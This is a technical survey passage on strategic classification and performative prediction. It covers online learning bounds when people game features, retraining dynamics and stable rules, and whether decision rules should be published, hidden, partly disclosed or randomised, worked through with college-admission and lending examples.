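Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, gave a method with low Stackelberg regret for a decision maker that knows neither people's costs nor their true features. The decision maker sees only the features people show and, afterwards, their true label. Dong and colleagues assumed that only unqualified people manipulate their features, because a spam filter should not achieve its accuracy by forcing honest senders to disguise their messages too.

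Their method needs the decision maker's loss to be a convex function of the rule's weights, so that the loss has no false low points and small downhill steps lead towards the best rule. People's responses can make the loss non-convex. Dong and colleagues proved that it stays convex if the cost depends only on the change in features, is convex and positive for any real change, and grows faster than in proportion to the size of the change. For example, if a linear rule has weights β, people want the highest possible score, and the cost is half the squared distance moved, then a person with features x moves to x + β and scores β·x + |β|². This score is convex in β, and so is the decision maker's loss. If the cost grew only in proportion to distance, a person would either not move or keep gaining the further they moved.

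When a person manipulates, the decision maker can't calculate how to adjust the rule to reduce the loss, because it doesn't know how that person would have responded to a slightly different rule. Instead, it adds a small random change to each rule and estimates the slope from the resulting loss. With m features and n rounds, the regret is of order √m·n^(3/4) if a constant share of people manipulate, and √n if nobody does. To halve its average regret, the decision maker needs 16 times as many rounds with manipulation and four times as many without it. These results apply to smoother measures of loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. Sundaram and colleagues note that they don't apply to the number of mistakes.

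Standard methods can fail completely when the goal is to make few mistakes. The perceptron, a classic algorithm for learning linear rules, adds the features of anyone it wrongly rejects to its weights and subtracts those of anyone it wrongly accepts. Suppose the college accepts applicants for whom 5 × score − 3 is at least 0, a threshold of 0.6. An unqualified applicant with a true score of 0.45 raises their visible score to 0.6 and gets in. The perceptron subtracts 0.6 from the weight and 1 from the constant, which leaves 4.4 × score − 4 and a threshold of about 0.91. A qualified applicant with a true score of 0.6 then applies but can't raise it to the new threshold, and is rejected. The perceptron adds back what it had subtracted and returns to the first rule. If the two kinds of applicant keep alternating, it misjudges every one of them, though a threshold of 0.7 would be right every time.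 *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2021) gives a modified version that makes only a limited number of mistakes.

### Why halving fails and what replaces it

Halving is the textbook method for a finite class H that contains a perfect rule. The decision maker follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistake so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules drop out, so with 1,000 rules the decision maker makes at most nine mistakes.

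Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, showed that halving can keep making mistakes forever when people respond. In their example, the manipulation graph is a star with one central profile and Δ outer ones, and people can move between the centre and any outer profile. The class has Δ rules, each of which accepts a different outer profile and nothing else. Qualified applicants keep arriving at the centre. At most one rule accepts any given profile, so the majority vote rejects every profile. The applicants stay at the centre, and the college wrongly rejects them. If the college had used any single rule, they would have moved to the profile it accepts and been admitted, so halving never eliminates a rule.

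Counting votes on outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Every rule would let in a person who starts at the centre, so the majority now accepts the central profile. Unqualified people from the outer profiles then move there. The decision maker sees them only at the centre, so it can't tell which outer profile they came from and therefore which rule to discard.

The solution is to accept a profile with far less than a majority. Ahmadi and colleagues accept it if at least a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules do, where Δ is now the largest number of neighbours of any profile in the graph. There are two kinds of mistake:

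- If the decision maker accepts an unqualified person, every rule that accepts the profile they showed must be wrong. These rules make up at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the total, and they drop out.
- If it rejects a qualified person, that person had no accepted profile within reach and did not move. Each of the at most Δ + 1 profiles open to them had less than 1/(Δ + 2) of the votes. More than 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules therefore reject all of those profiles, and these rules drop out.

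Either way the class shrinks by a fixed share, so the learner makes at most (Δ + 2) ln|H| mistakes. With 1,000 rules and ten neighbours, the limit is 82. Ahmadi and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes on the star.

The guarantee weakens if no rule in the class is perfect. The limit on mistakes then becomes e(Δ + 2) times the sum of ln|H| and the number of mistakes that the best rule makes. With ten neighbours, the multiplier is about 33, so if the best rule misjudges 4% of people, the limit exceeds the number of people judged and guarantees nothing. Deterministic methods cannot avoid a multiplier that grows with Δ. On the star, an adversary who picks each applicant after seeing the rule can make any deterministic method wrong every time, while the best rule is wrong at most once in Δ rounds. Randomised methods avoid this multiplier,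 and *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) gives one whose regret over T rounds is of order √(T log|H|), the best possible.

Cohen and colleagues extended the deterministic bounds to infinite classes by using the Littlestone dimension, which plays the role of the VC dimension when cases arrive one by one. If a perfect rule exists and the decision maker sees each person's original features before publishing the rule, the best possible number of mistakes is of order d log k, where d is now the Littlestone dimension. If the decision maker learns about the person's features only afterwards, the number is of order dk, up to logarithmic factors. With k = 1,000 alternatives per person, log k is about 10, so seeing the original features first can reduce mistakes by a factor of roughly 100. These figures are for the hardest classes and graphs. *Strategic Littlestone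 Dimension* (2024) defines a measure that gives the best achievable number of mistakes for each class and graph, again for deterministic methods and a perfect rule.

The contrast largely disappears when the decision maker can train before its mistakes count. It can collect people's true features by accepting everyone for a while, which gives them no reason to change anything. In a live lending system, this would mean making real loans to everyone, including people who won't repay.

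Lenders and employers also never find out whether the people they rejected would have done well. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (2023) studies this one-sided feedback for people whose original features come from a fixed distribution. Its algorithm achieves regret of about √T by a stricter standard than Stackelberg regret. But the algorithm learns only from data that is certain to be unaltered, and its regret bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of features. The bound might therefore be useless to a lender that uses many features and has few applicants.

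## Repeated retraining, the order of moves and where the process settles

The learning methods described so far try to anticipate how people will respond. Many organisations take a simpler approach: whenever a model's performance drops, they retrain it on recent data and deploy the new version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a theory of this practice. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is the special case in which the data change because people alter their features.

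### Stable rules and optimal rules

Let θ stand for the numbers that define a rule, such as a threshold, and D(θ) for the data that result once the rule is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the rule does on a case z.

- An optimal rule is the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ).
- A stable rule θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ_S), the data that θ_S itself brings about.

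To find an optimal rule, the decision maker has to consider how the data would change under every alternative. In strategic classification, an optimal rule corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium. A stable rule only has to be the best one for the data that arise while it is in use, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares stable rules to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to doubt the rule even if a better one exists.

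### The college retrains

The college from the threshold example starts with a threshold of 0.5 again. Applicants can still raise their scores by up to 0.2 without becoming better students. Each year the college looks at the scores last year's applicants showed, finds out who was qualified, and picks the threshold that would have led to the fewest mistakes.

In the first year, every applicant with a true score between 0.3 and 0.5 shows exactly 0.5. These applicants are unqualified, so the college raises its threshold just above 0.5, to 0.51 if it records scores to two decimals. The college goes no higher because honest, qualified applicants have scores just above 0.5. The next year, a crowd gathers at 0.51, and the college raises the threshold again.

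At a threshold t between 0.5 and 0.7, the crowd consists of people with true scores from t − 0.2 to t. Its unqualified members make up 0.7 − t of all applicants, and its qualified members make up t − 0.5.

| Threshold | Unqualified people in the crowd | Qualified people in the crowd | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | none | threshold rises |
| 0.55 | 15% | 5% | threshold rises |
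| 0.60 | 10% | 10% | no change |
| 0.65 | 5% | 15% | no change |
| 0.70 | none | 20% | no change |

The threshold stops at 0.6 because from that point on the qualified people in the crowd start to outnumber the unqualified ones, so rejecting the crowd would no longer reduce mistakes. The college still wrongly accepts 10% of applicants, although a threshold of 0.7 would make no mistakes. But based on last year's scores, a threshold of 0.7 appears to wrongly reject 20% of applicants, namely the qualified half of the crowd at 0.6 and the honest applicants between 0.6 and 0.7. The college can't see from these scores that the qualified people would move up to 0.7.

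Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is stable, including the optimal one, but retraining from below reaches 0.6 first, which is the least accurate of them. That threshold also places the smallest burden on qualified applicants, averaging 0.05, compared with 0.20 at 0.7. A college that starts at 0.8 doesn't move down to 0.7 either, because it finds that it rejected qualified people with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, lowers its threshold to 0.5 to include them, and then starts raising it again.

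That correction requires the college to know how good the rejected applicants were. With outcomes only for accepted applicants, it could still move from 0.5 to 0.6. But at 0.8 every accepted applicant is qualified, so the college would see no mistakes and keep wrongly rejecting 10% of applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, constructed a case in which retraining on accepted people alone selects the model furthest from the right one, even though nobody responds to the model. They propose assuming the worst about rejected applicants, within known limits on how likely each is to repay. In a lending simulation, this performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known.

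### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable rule if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data: if the rule changes by some distance, the data shift by at most ε times that distance. The shift is measured by how far the cases must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The smoothness β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a large γ means that the best rule has a clearly lower loss than its neighbours. People's reactions must be weak compared with how sharply the loss curves around the best rule. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ.

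One example is a forecast that partly fulfils itself. Everyone has a feature X that is either 1 or −1, and the forecast gives a probability of ½ + θX. Suppose the actual probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so a larger θ makes the outcome more certain. Retraining sets the next θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching a stable value of 0.25. The optimal θ is ⅓. Its forecasts exaggerate, but they push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which is all that retraining does.

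If people react weakly, the stable and optimal rules are close together. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. Retraining is therefore a reasonable substitute for computing the Stackelberg equilibrium for a lender whose applicants can barely alter their features.

This theorem doesn't cover the college, even though its applicants react only moderately. When the threshold rises by 0.01, the shown scores shift by about 0.004 on average, so ε is about 0.4. But the college's loss is a count of mistakes, which jumps when the threshold passes an applicant's score, so it is neither smooth nor strongly convex. The theorem applies to losses that are both, such as that of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

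### When people react strongly

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions fails. In the simplest case, a forecaster announces a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists. Even when stable rules exist, they may be hard to compute. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding one becomes PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient method for that problem.

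Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses earlier snapshots of the data as well as the latest one. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, showed that if the decision maker chooses at random among the models it has used, and the average regret of its learning method shrinks to zero, this mixture becomes stable however people respond. In the example above, a forecaster who averages all past outcomes announces 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching ½. About half the outcomes are then 1, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better on them.

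This result uses ordinary regret, which was also zero for the college that misjudged 40% of its applicants. So the theorem guarantees that the process settles, but the mixture it settles on may be inaccurate.

Another remedy is to penalise large predictions. Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, so that watch time equals the video's quality plus twice the prediction. For a video of quality 1, retraining from zero gives predictions of 1, 3, 7 and so on without limit. Hardt (2026) proved in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a large enough penalty stops this growth in models of this kind. With a penalty that divides each new prediction by 4, the predictions settle at half the quality, which is too low but still ranks the videos correctly.

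Anagnostides and colleagues had warned that a strong penalty can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Hardt's result addresses this concern for cases where part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and the rest rises in proportion to the prediction. Gaming at a threshold is different because the college's predictions don't change who is qualified, and the meaning of a shown score changes abruptly at the threshold.

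### If a few applicants never respond

The college's threshold settled at 0.6, but Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that this depends on every applicant being perfectly strategic. If any share of randomly chosen applicants, however small, never change their features, no stable threshold exists, and retraining swings between two extremes.

Suppose 10% of the college's applicants never change their scores. The threshold rises to 0.6 much as before, but the college now rejects qualified applicants, 1% of the total, whose honest scores fall between 0.5 and 0.6. Almost nobody else shows a score in that range, because the strategic applicants have all left it, so lowering the threshold to 0.5 looks like an easy way to avoid these mistakes. When the college lowers it, strategic applicants gather at 0.5, the college wrongly accepts 18% of all applicants, and the threshold starts rising again.

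Jagadeesan and colleagues take this as another reason to distrust exact best response, because the empty range below the threshold causes the swings. A set of American credit scores from 2003 was spread continuously with no such gap, even though lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620. Letting costs vary between people doesn't fill the gap in the model, since cost affects whether someone moves but not where they aim. Letting people respond only approximately optimally doesn't fill it either, because they would still never stop short of the threshold, whereas participants in a field experiment did.

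In the noisy-response model, agents' errors about the rule follow a bell curve, so some people overshoot, others fall short, and the distribution of scores becomes smooth. This guarantees at least one locally stable rule, meaning that no small adjustment to the rule would perform better on the data it produces. The guarantee holds even if some agents never respond. The noise also makes the population less sensitive to changes in the rule. The bound on that sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the errors, so convergence is hardest to guarantee when agents game the rule almost perfectly.

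Noise also changes which threshold is best. In a crude version of the model, half the college's applicants overestimate the threshold t by 0.1 and half underestimate it by 0.1. Those who underestimate it aim for t − 0.1, so they get in only if their true score is at least t. Those who overestimate it aim for t + 0.1 and get in if their true score is at least t − 0.1. The college does best with a threshold anywhere between 0.5 and 0.6, and misjudges 5% of applicants. If it assumed perfect gaming and chose 0.7, it would wrongly reject 15%.

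Jagadeesan and colleagues proved a general form of this for a single score. They considered all models in which nobody puts more into raising their score than acceptance is worth and nobody loses from a lower threshold. Under mild conditions, perfect best response produces the highest optimal threshold among these models, and so the greatest burden on qualified people. A decision maker who is unsure how well people game its rule should therefore not treat perfect gaming as a neutral default.

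### Who moves first

So far the decision maker has moved first and the agents have responded. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on who adapts faster. Suppose spammers rewrite their messages once a week and the filter retrains every few hours. The current filter then hardly matters to a spammer, because retrained versions will be in place for most of the week. A spammer who plans ahead picks the messages that will do best after the filter has adjusted to them. The slower side has in effect committed to a choice, which makes it the leader in the Stackelberg game.

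Groups of ride-share drivers have manipulated pricing algorithms by logging off together, waiting for the apparent shortage to raise fares, and then logging back on. This kind of planning benefits only people who will still be affected by the rule after it changes. A student who applies to college once, for example, gains nothing from a change in next year's threshold.

Zrnic and colleagues proved that if the platform and the agents adapt at sufficiently different speeds and both learn reasonably well, play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. A platform with plenty of data can therefore decide who leads by choosing how often to retrain. In some cases, both sides do better when the agents lead.

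In a simple version of their linear regression example, an outcome rises one for one with a feature that has mean 0 and variance 1. Agents want high predictions and can add up to 2 to the feature. If everyone adds μ, the decision maker's best slope is 1/(1 + μ²), so the agents gain μ/(1 + μ²).

| Who leads | Amount agents add | Slope of the rule | Agents' gain | Decision maker's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
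| Decision maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Agents | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the decision maker moves first, it chooses a low slope to limit the damage, because any positive slope makes agents add the full 2. Agents add less when they move first, because they know heavy manipulation would make the decision maker discount the feature.

This example is fragile because the rule has no constant term. Everyone's feature rises by the same amount, so a decision maker who could add a constant would cancel the rise and lose nothing under either order. Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression in which only unqualified agents manipulate, where a constant can't simply undo the shift. They show that neither side does worse when the agents lead, and in simulations both often did strictly better. The advantage disappeared when agents could change their features only slightly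 or when most agents were qualified.

### When agents affect one another

In the regression example, the agents also have to act as a group to hold back. A single agent has almost no effect on the slope, so each would gain by adding the full 2 while the others held back. Drivers can coordinate through a chat group, but thousands of loan applicants who don't know each other probably can't.

Most models leave out the effects of one agent's choices on another. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) includes them in a model where the decision maker commits to a rule and the agents then play a game among themselves. The solution is a Stackelberg-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own features, given the rule and what the others do. Under suitable conditions, the decision maker can still learn a good rule from a limited sample. However, the agents' game may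 have several equilibria, in which case the rule alone doesn't determine how they will behave.

The number of decision makers may also matter. Couto, Barsotti and Santos, in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (2026), modelled a population of banks, each with a medium or a high threshold. Good applicants can pay to strengthen their applications or do nothing. Bad applicants can fake theirs at a low cost or truly improve at a higher one. Banks with a medium threshold accept everybody, while those with a high threshold accept only good applicants who have paid. Banks and applicants tend to copy others of their own kind who are doing better, with some randomness.

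Two outcomes tend to last. In one, banks are strict, good applicants make the effort to meet the standard, and bad applicants fake without success. The banks make no mistakes, but the burden falls on good applicants, as it does at the college's threshold of 0.7. In the other, banks are lenient, good applicants do nothing, and bad applicants fake successfully. The lenient outcome is robust only if the share of good applicants exceeds λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the loss on a bad loan and ρ is the gain on a good one. The simulations use λ = 50 and ρ = 15, so the share must exceed 77%.

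With 80% good applicants and 100 banks in a total population of 300, the lenient outcome predominated, but the strict outcome became much more common with only 10 banks. The strict outcome was most common with about 30 banks, so the effect doesn't grow steadily as the number of banks falls. One bank's switch can more easily spread to all the others by chance in a small group, but fewer banks also make fewer switches. Even when Couto and colleagues made the medium banks immune to faking, a population with 10 banks and equal numbers of good and bad applicants spent about 14% of the time in the strict outcome. Applicants in this model meet banks at random and can't choose a more lenient one, so these results come from chance and imitation and don't measure the market power of a few large lenders.

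## Publishing, hiding or randomising the rule

In most of the models so far, the decision maker publishes its rule. It could also keep the rule secret, disclose part of it, or make some decisions at random. Each of these alternatives leaves applicants unsure what will get them accepted, and the results depend on whether this uncertainty mainly hinders unqualified applicants or qualified ones.

### Keeping the rule secret

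If applicants knew nothing about the college's threshold, they would have no particular score to aim for. The college could then set it at 0.5 and judge everyone correctly, and nobody would put money or effort into raising their score. No published threshold does as well, since even 0.7 makes qualified people put money or effort into reaching it. Decision makers also keep rules secret for reasons that have little to do with gaming. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* mentions trade secrets, such as the formula behind the American FICO credit score, and the protection of private data.

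Keeping a rule secret is difficult because secrets leak and people can work out the rule from its results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, give the example of SCHUFA, a secret German credit score that a campaign tried to reconstruct from data donated by the public. A threshold on one score is especially easy to find. If 100 past applicants to the college compare their scores and results, they can usually place the threshold within about 0.02. Sundaram and colleagues add that the law sometimes requires transparency. Even a duty to explain individual decisions weakens secrecy, because applicants learn something about the rule from every explained rejection. Publishing the rule also has drawbacks, which researchers have measured in a field experiment in Kenya.

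### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues studied a firm that prepares for gaming but hides its rule anyway. The firm picks a rule f that would work well if everyone knew it, and hopes that it will work about as well in secret. Applicants see the features and results of some earlier cases, form an estimate f̂ of the rule, and respond to that estimate. The price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

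the firm's error when people respond to f̂ minus its error when they respond to f itself.

Suppose the college hides its threshold of 0.7 and applicants believe it is 0.69. Everyone with a true score between 0.49 and 0.69 moves up to 0.69, and those between 0.69 and 0.7 stay where they are because they expect to be admitted. The college therefore rejects every qualified applicant with a true score below 0.7, who make up 20% of the population. With a published threshold, it would have made no mistakes. An overestimate causes far fewer mistakes. If applicants believe the threshold is 0.71, only those between 0.5 and 0.51 give up, so the college wrongly rejects 1% of the population.

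Hiding f can only turn acceptances into rejections, because anyone willing to move to a point that f accepts would also do so if they knew the rule. Let E be the group who would be accepted under the published rule but not under the hidden one. Secrecy adds a mistake for each qualified member of E and removes one for each unqualified member. The published rule wrongly accepts every unqualified member, so their share of the population is at most err(f, f). The price of opacity must therefore be positive if E makes up more than 2·err(f, f) of the population.

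That condition is easiest to meet when the published rule is accurate. When the rule is poor, hiding it can happen to reduce error. If the college naively sets its threshold at 0.5 and applicants believe it is 0.49, unqualified applicants raise their scores only to 0.49 and are rejected, so the college's error falls from 20% to zero. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price of opacity in one simulation, meaning that hiding the rule reduced error.

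They then simulated applicants using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had a few earlier cases to learn from, and by about 4 points when each had 4,096. Applicants with few contacts to learn from fared worst. The labels were Prosper's own risk grades, so the test measured agreement with those grades and not whether borrowers repaid.

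These figures compare hidden and published versions of the same rule, so they don't show that publishing beats every form of secrecy. If the college knew that applicants always guess 0.01 too low, it could choose a secret threshold of 0.5 and make no mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues proved that a firm can learn a good rule from a sample in the usual way if it knows how applicants form their estimates. A firm that hides its rule usually lacks this knowledge.

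The price of opacity also depends on applicants trusting their estimates. Someone who believes the threshold is 0.69 could aim for 0.71 to be safe, and would then be accepted at an extra cost of 0.1. Ghalme and colleagues leave more detailed models of such caution to future work.

### Disclosing part of the rule

Firms often disclose only some information about a rule. A technology company may tell job candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees, and a lender may say that it ignores collateral. In the model of *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, applicants who hear such an announcement discard the rules it excludes and keep the relative probabilities they gave to the rest. They then choose the features that maximise their chance of acceptance minus the cost of changing their features.

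Suppose the college's threshold is 0.6, and applicants initially think that any threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

| Announcement | Lowest true score that gets in | Share misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 10% (qualified people rejected) |
| "Between 0.55 and 0.7" | 0.5 | none |
| "Exactly 0.6" | 0.4 | 10% (unqualified people admitted) |

Without an announcement, applicants think that raising their score by 0.1 improves their chances by only 10 percentage points. The increase costs 0.5, so nobody moves. After the middle announcement, they think each 0.1 within the range adds about 67 points, so anyone who moves goes to 0.7 to be certain. This is worth the cost only to people who start above 0.5. The middle announcement therefore gives qualified applicants enough information to get in, but its vagueness leads them to aim for a score that isn't worth the cost to unqualified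 applicants.

The college could have achieved the same result by publishing a threshold of 0.7. But partial disclosure can beat the best published rule. In one example from the paper, two-thirds of applicants are qualified and share one profile. The unqualified third can copy that profile, but doing so uses up three-quarters of what acceptance is worth to them. They will copy it if a published rule accepts it, so every published rule misjudges at least a third of applicants. If partial disclosure leaves them thinking the profile has only an even chance of acceptance, copying isn't worthwhile, and a rule that accepts the profile makes no mistakes.

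In this model, applicants never ask why the decision maker chose a particular announcement. Real applicants might, and they could also learn from last year's results, so the benefit may not last. Partial disclosure also makes the applicant's choice harder, because computing the best response to uncertain rules is intractable in general, though feasible for linear rules with few features.

### Lotteries that remove the reason to game

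A college can also publish its rule in full but have the rule admit some applicants by lottery. Suppose it rejects everyone with a score below 0.4, accepts everyone above 0.6, and accepts those in between with probability 5(x − 0.4), where x is the score. An applicant at 0.45 then has a 25% chance. Raising a score by 0.1 within this range improves the chance of admission by 50 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to the applicant but also costs 0.5, so nobody gains by gaming the rule.

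Applicants between 0.4 and 0.5 make up 10% of the population, and the college wrongly accepts a quarter of them on average. It also wrongly rejects a quarter of those between 0.5 and 0.6. The expected error is therefore 5%.

| Published rule | Share misjudged | Spending by qualified people, averaged over all applicants | Accuracy minus this spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 20% | 0 | 0.80 |
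| Threshold of 0.7 | none | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ramp from 0.4 to 0.6 | 5% | 0 | 0.95 |

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, call the quantity in the last column efficiency. They proved that when a rule uses a single feature, lowering that feature is free, and a detour never costs less than a direct move, there is always a rule that achieves the highest possible efficiency and gives nobody a reason to move. In the college example, the ramp is that rule.

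The proof starts from any rule and replaces each person's chance of acceptance with the best net benefit they could have obtained by moving, which is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of moving. Nobody then has a reason to move. Qualified people lose some chance of acceptance, but no more than they save in costs. Unqualified people also lose some chance, which makes the rule more accurate. Applying this to the 0.7 threshold produces a ramp from 0.5 to 0.7 with the same efficiency of 0.90. Shifting the ramp down by 0.1 raises efficiency to 0.95.

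The theorem fails if qualified people's spending counts for less than accuracy. A college that cares only about accuracy would still choose the 0.7 threshold.

### When randomness also improves accuracy

The 0.7 threshold is perfectly accurate because reaching it isn't worth the effort for unqualified people. Sometimes no such threshold exists. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the population is qualified and has the top score of 2, while the other half has a score of 1 and can reach 2 with effort equal to half the value of acceptance. Every fixed rule treats the two groups alike, so it is wrong half the time. If the decision maker instead accepts everyone who shows a 2 and half of those who show a 1, nobody gains by changing their score, and the error falls to 25%. Fixed rules based on the books in a family's home have the same problem if any family can afford to fill every shelf.

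Braverman and Garg's other example is less convincing. Qualified people with a score of 2 and unqualified people with a score of 1 can switch to each other's score at no cost, yet a lottery separates them almost perfectly. The lottery works because people in the model choose the highest chance of acceptance that is worth its cost, even if another option would give them an equal or larger net gain. If people maximise their net gain, both groups have the same options, and the result depends entirely on how they break a tie.

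### Keeping the promise, and noise as a substitute

The ramp works only if the college keeps its promise to use it. Once applicants have submitted honest scores, the college could accept everyone at 0.5 or above and make no mistakes. Applicants who expect this will start gaming their scores again. Braverman and Garg proved that every lottery that is more accurate than the best fixed rule creates a similar temptation.

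Competition between colleges can make gaming worthwhile again. Suppose five colleges use the same ramp with independent draws, and an applicant needs only one place. An applicant with a score of 0.4 has no chance at any of them, but spending 0.2 to reach 0.44 gives a 20% chance at each college and a 67% chance of at least one place. The colleges would have to coordinate their lotteries to prevent this.

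Noisy measurements can provide the randomness without requiring the college to commit to a lottery. Suppose the college sees only an exam result, which equals the applicant's score plus a random error spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepts anyone with a result of at least 0.5. An applicant can raise the underlying score by cramming but can't control the error. The chance of admission is then the same as under the ramp. The college has no reason to depart from this rule, because it can't see the underlying score and 0.5 is the best cut-off for the results it has. Braverman and Garg therefore suggest that limiting the information a decision maker sees may be easier than making it keep to a lottery.

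Noise can also help when people face different costs. In the earlier example, raising a score cost half the applicants 5 per unit and the other half 10. A fixed threshold of 0.65 misjudges 5% of each group, wrongly admitting people from the low-cost group and wrongly rejecting people from the high-cost group. The noisy exam also misjudges 5% of each group, but both groups have the same chance of admission at any given score, and nobody spends anything on raising their score.

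Braverman and Garg studied two groups of different sizes with normally distributed scores. They proved that the most accurate fixed rule is less accurate for the smaller group, whether that group finds gaming harder or easier, as long as the difference in difficulty is not too large. Enough noise makes accuracy equal for both groups, and in some cases it also raises overall accuracy. Once there is enough noise to stop gaming, adding more only causes mistakes.

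### Seeing the odds or seeing the drawn rule

The college could also implement the ramp by drawing a threshold at random between 0.4 and 0.6, but only after applicants have chosen their scores. If they see the threshold first, they game it like any other, and the college misjudges 20% of applicants on average.

Ahmadi and colleagues found that a learner that judges one applicant at a time can do better by revealing the rule it drew than by hiding it. Their result again uses the star of one central profile and several outer ones, with a different rule accepting each outer profile. Suppose there are ten outer profiles and the learner picks one of the ten rules at random. If applicants see the rule, a qualified applicant at the centre moves to the profile it accepts and gets in. An unqualified applicant at an outer profile gets in only if the rule accepts that profile, a 10% chance. If applicants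 know only the odds, each outer profile has a 10% chance of being accepted, so the learner wrongly rejects the qualified applicant 90% of the time.

Changing the lottery's odds doesn't solve the problem. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that when applicants respond to the odds, an adversary who chooses the applicants can force the learner to make at least Δ/4 times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule, where Δ is the number of outer profiles. The learner's regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of applicants, even if the learner uses a lottery that gives nobody a reason to move. Uncertainty prevents gaming by unqualified people on the ramp, but on the star it makes qualified people unable to find the profile they need.

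If applicants see which rule was drawn, average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Ahmadi and colleagues' methods have total regret of order T^(2/3) when the sequence of applicants is fixed in advance, and T^(3/4) when an adversary adapts it to the learner's choices. The learner accepts everyone in a few randomly chosen rounds and uses the true features it sees in those rounds to work out how every rule in the class would have performed.

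The method in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (February 2026) achieves regret of order √(T log|H|) for T applicants and |H| rules, even against an adaptive adversary. It does so by also learning from rejected applicants, who must be showing their true features. With 1,000 rules and a million applicants, ignoring constant factors, the older bound is about 67,000 extra mistakes and the new one about 2,600. The learner would accept everyone in only about 0.26% of rounds. However, it needs information about which moves are possible and whether the people it rejected were qualified, which a lender usually can't get.

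The method also needs the accept-everyone rule, which may lie outside the class. The paper proves that learners restricted to rules in the class can't always match the method's regret and may make extra mistakes in proportion to |H| over long runs.

If the class contains a perfect rule, any learner makes at least about the smaller of √(Td) and dΔ mistakes in the worst case, where T is the number of applicants, d is the Littlestone dimension and Δ is now the largest number of alternatives open to anyone. This is the first such lower bound that also applies to randomised methods. Deterministic methods already come within a logarithmic factor of dΔ, so randomness can substantially reduce mistakes only when T is below roughly dΔ², or about 100d applicants if each person has ten alternatives.

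### Do lotteries treat like cases differently?

A lottery can give two identical applicants different results, which Braverman and Garg note the law may forbid. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, argue that fixed thresholds are unfair in another way. With a published threshold of 0.7, an applicant with a true score of 0.501 spends 0.995 to reach it and gets in, while an almost equally qualified applicant at 0.499 spends nothing and stays out.

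Zuo and Khalili define individual fairness as a limit on how much expected results can differ between similar people:

|E[F(x₁)] − E[F(x₂)]| ≤ M·‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where F(x) is the decision for a person with features x, and M is a constant chosen in advance. They apply a similar limit to expected costs. A fixed threshold violates both limits for every M, because the outcome and the cost jump between people who are arbitrarily close. Their proof assumes that people's scores differ at least in proportion to their features, which in practice restricts it to a single feature.

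A random threshold can satisfy both limits if it is drawn from a wide enough range. Suppose the college picks a threshold uniformly at random between 0.6 and 0.8 and announces it before applicants respond. The chance of admission then rises steadily for true scores from 0.4 to 0.6, and applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 have chances that differ by only one percentage point. The expected error is 5%, as under the ramp, but qualified people still have to raise their scores to reach the announced threshold.

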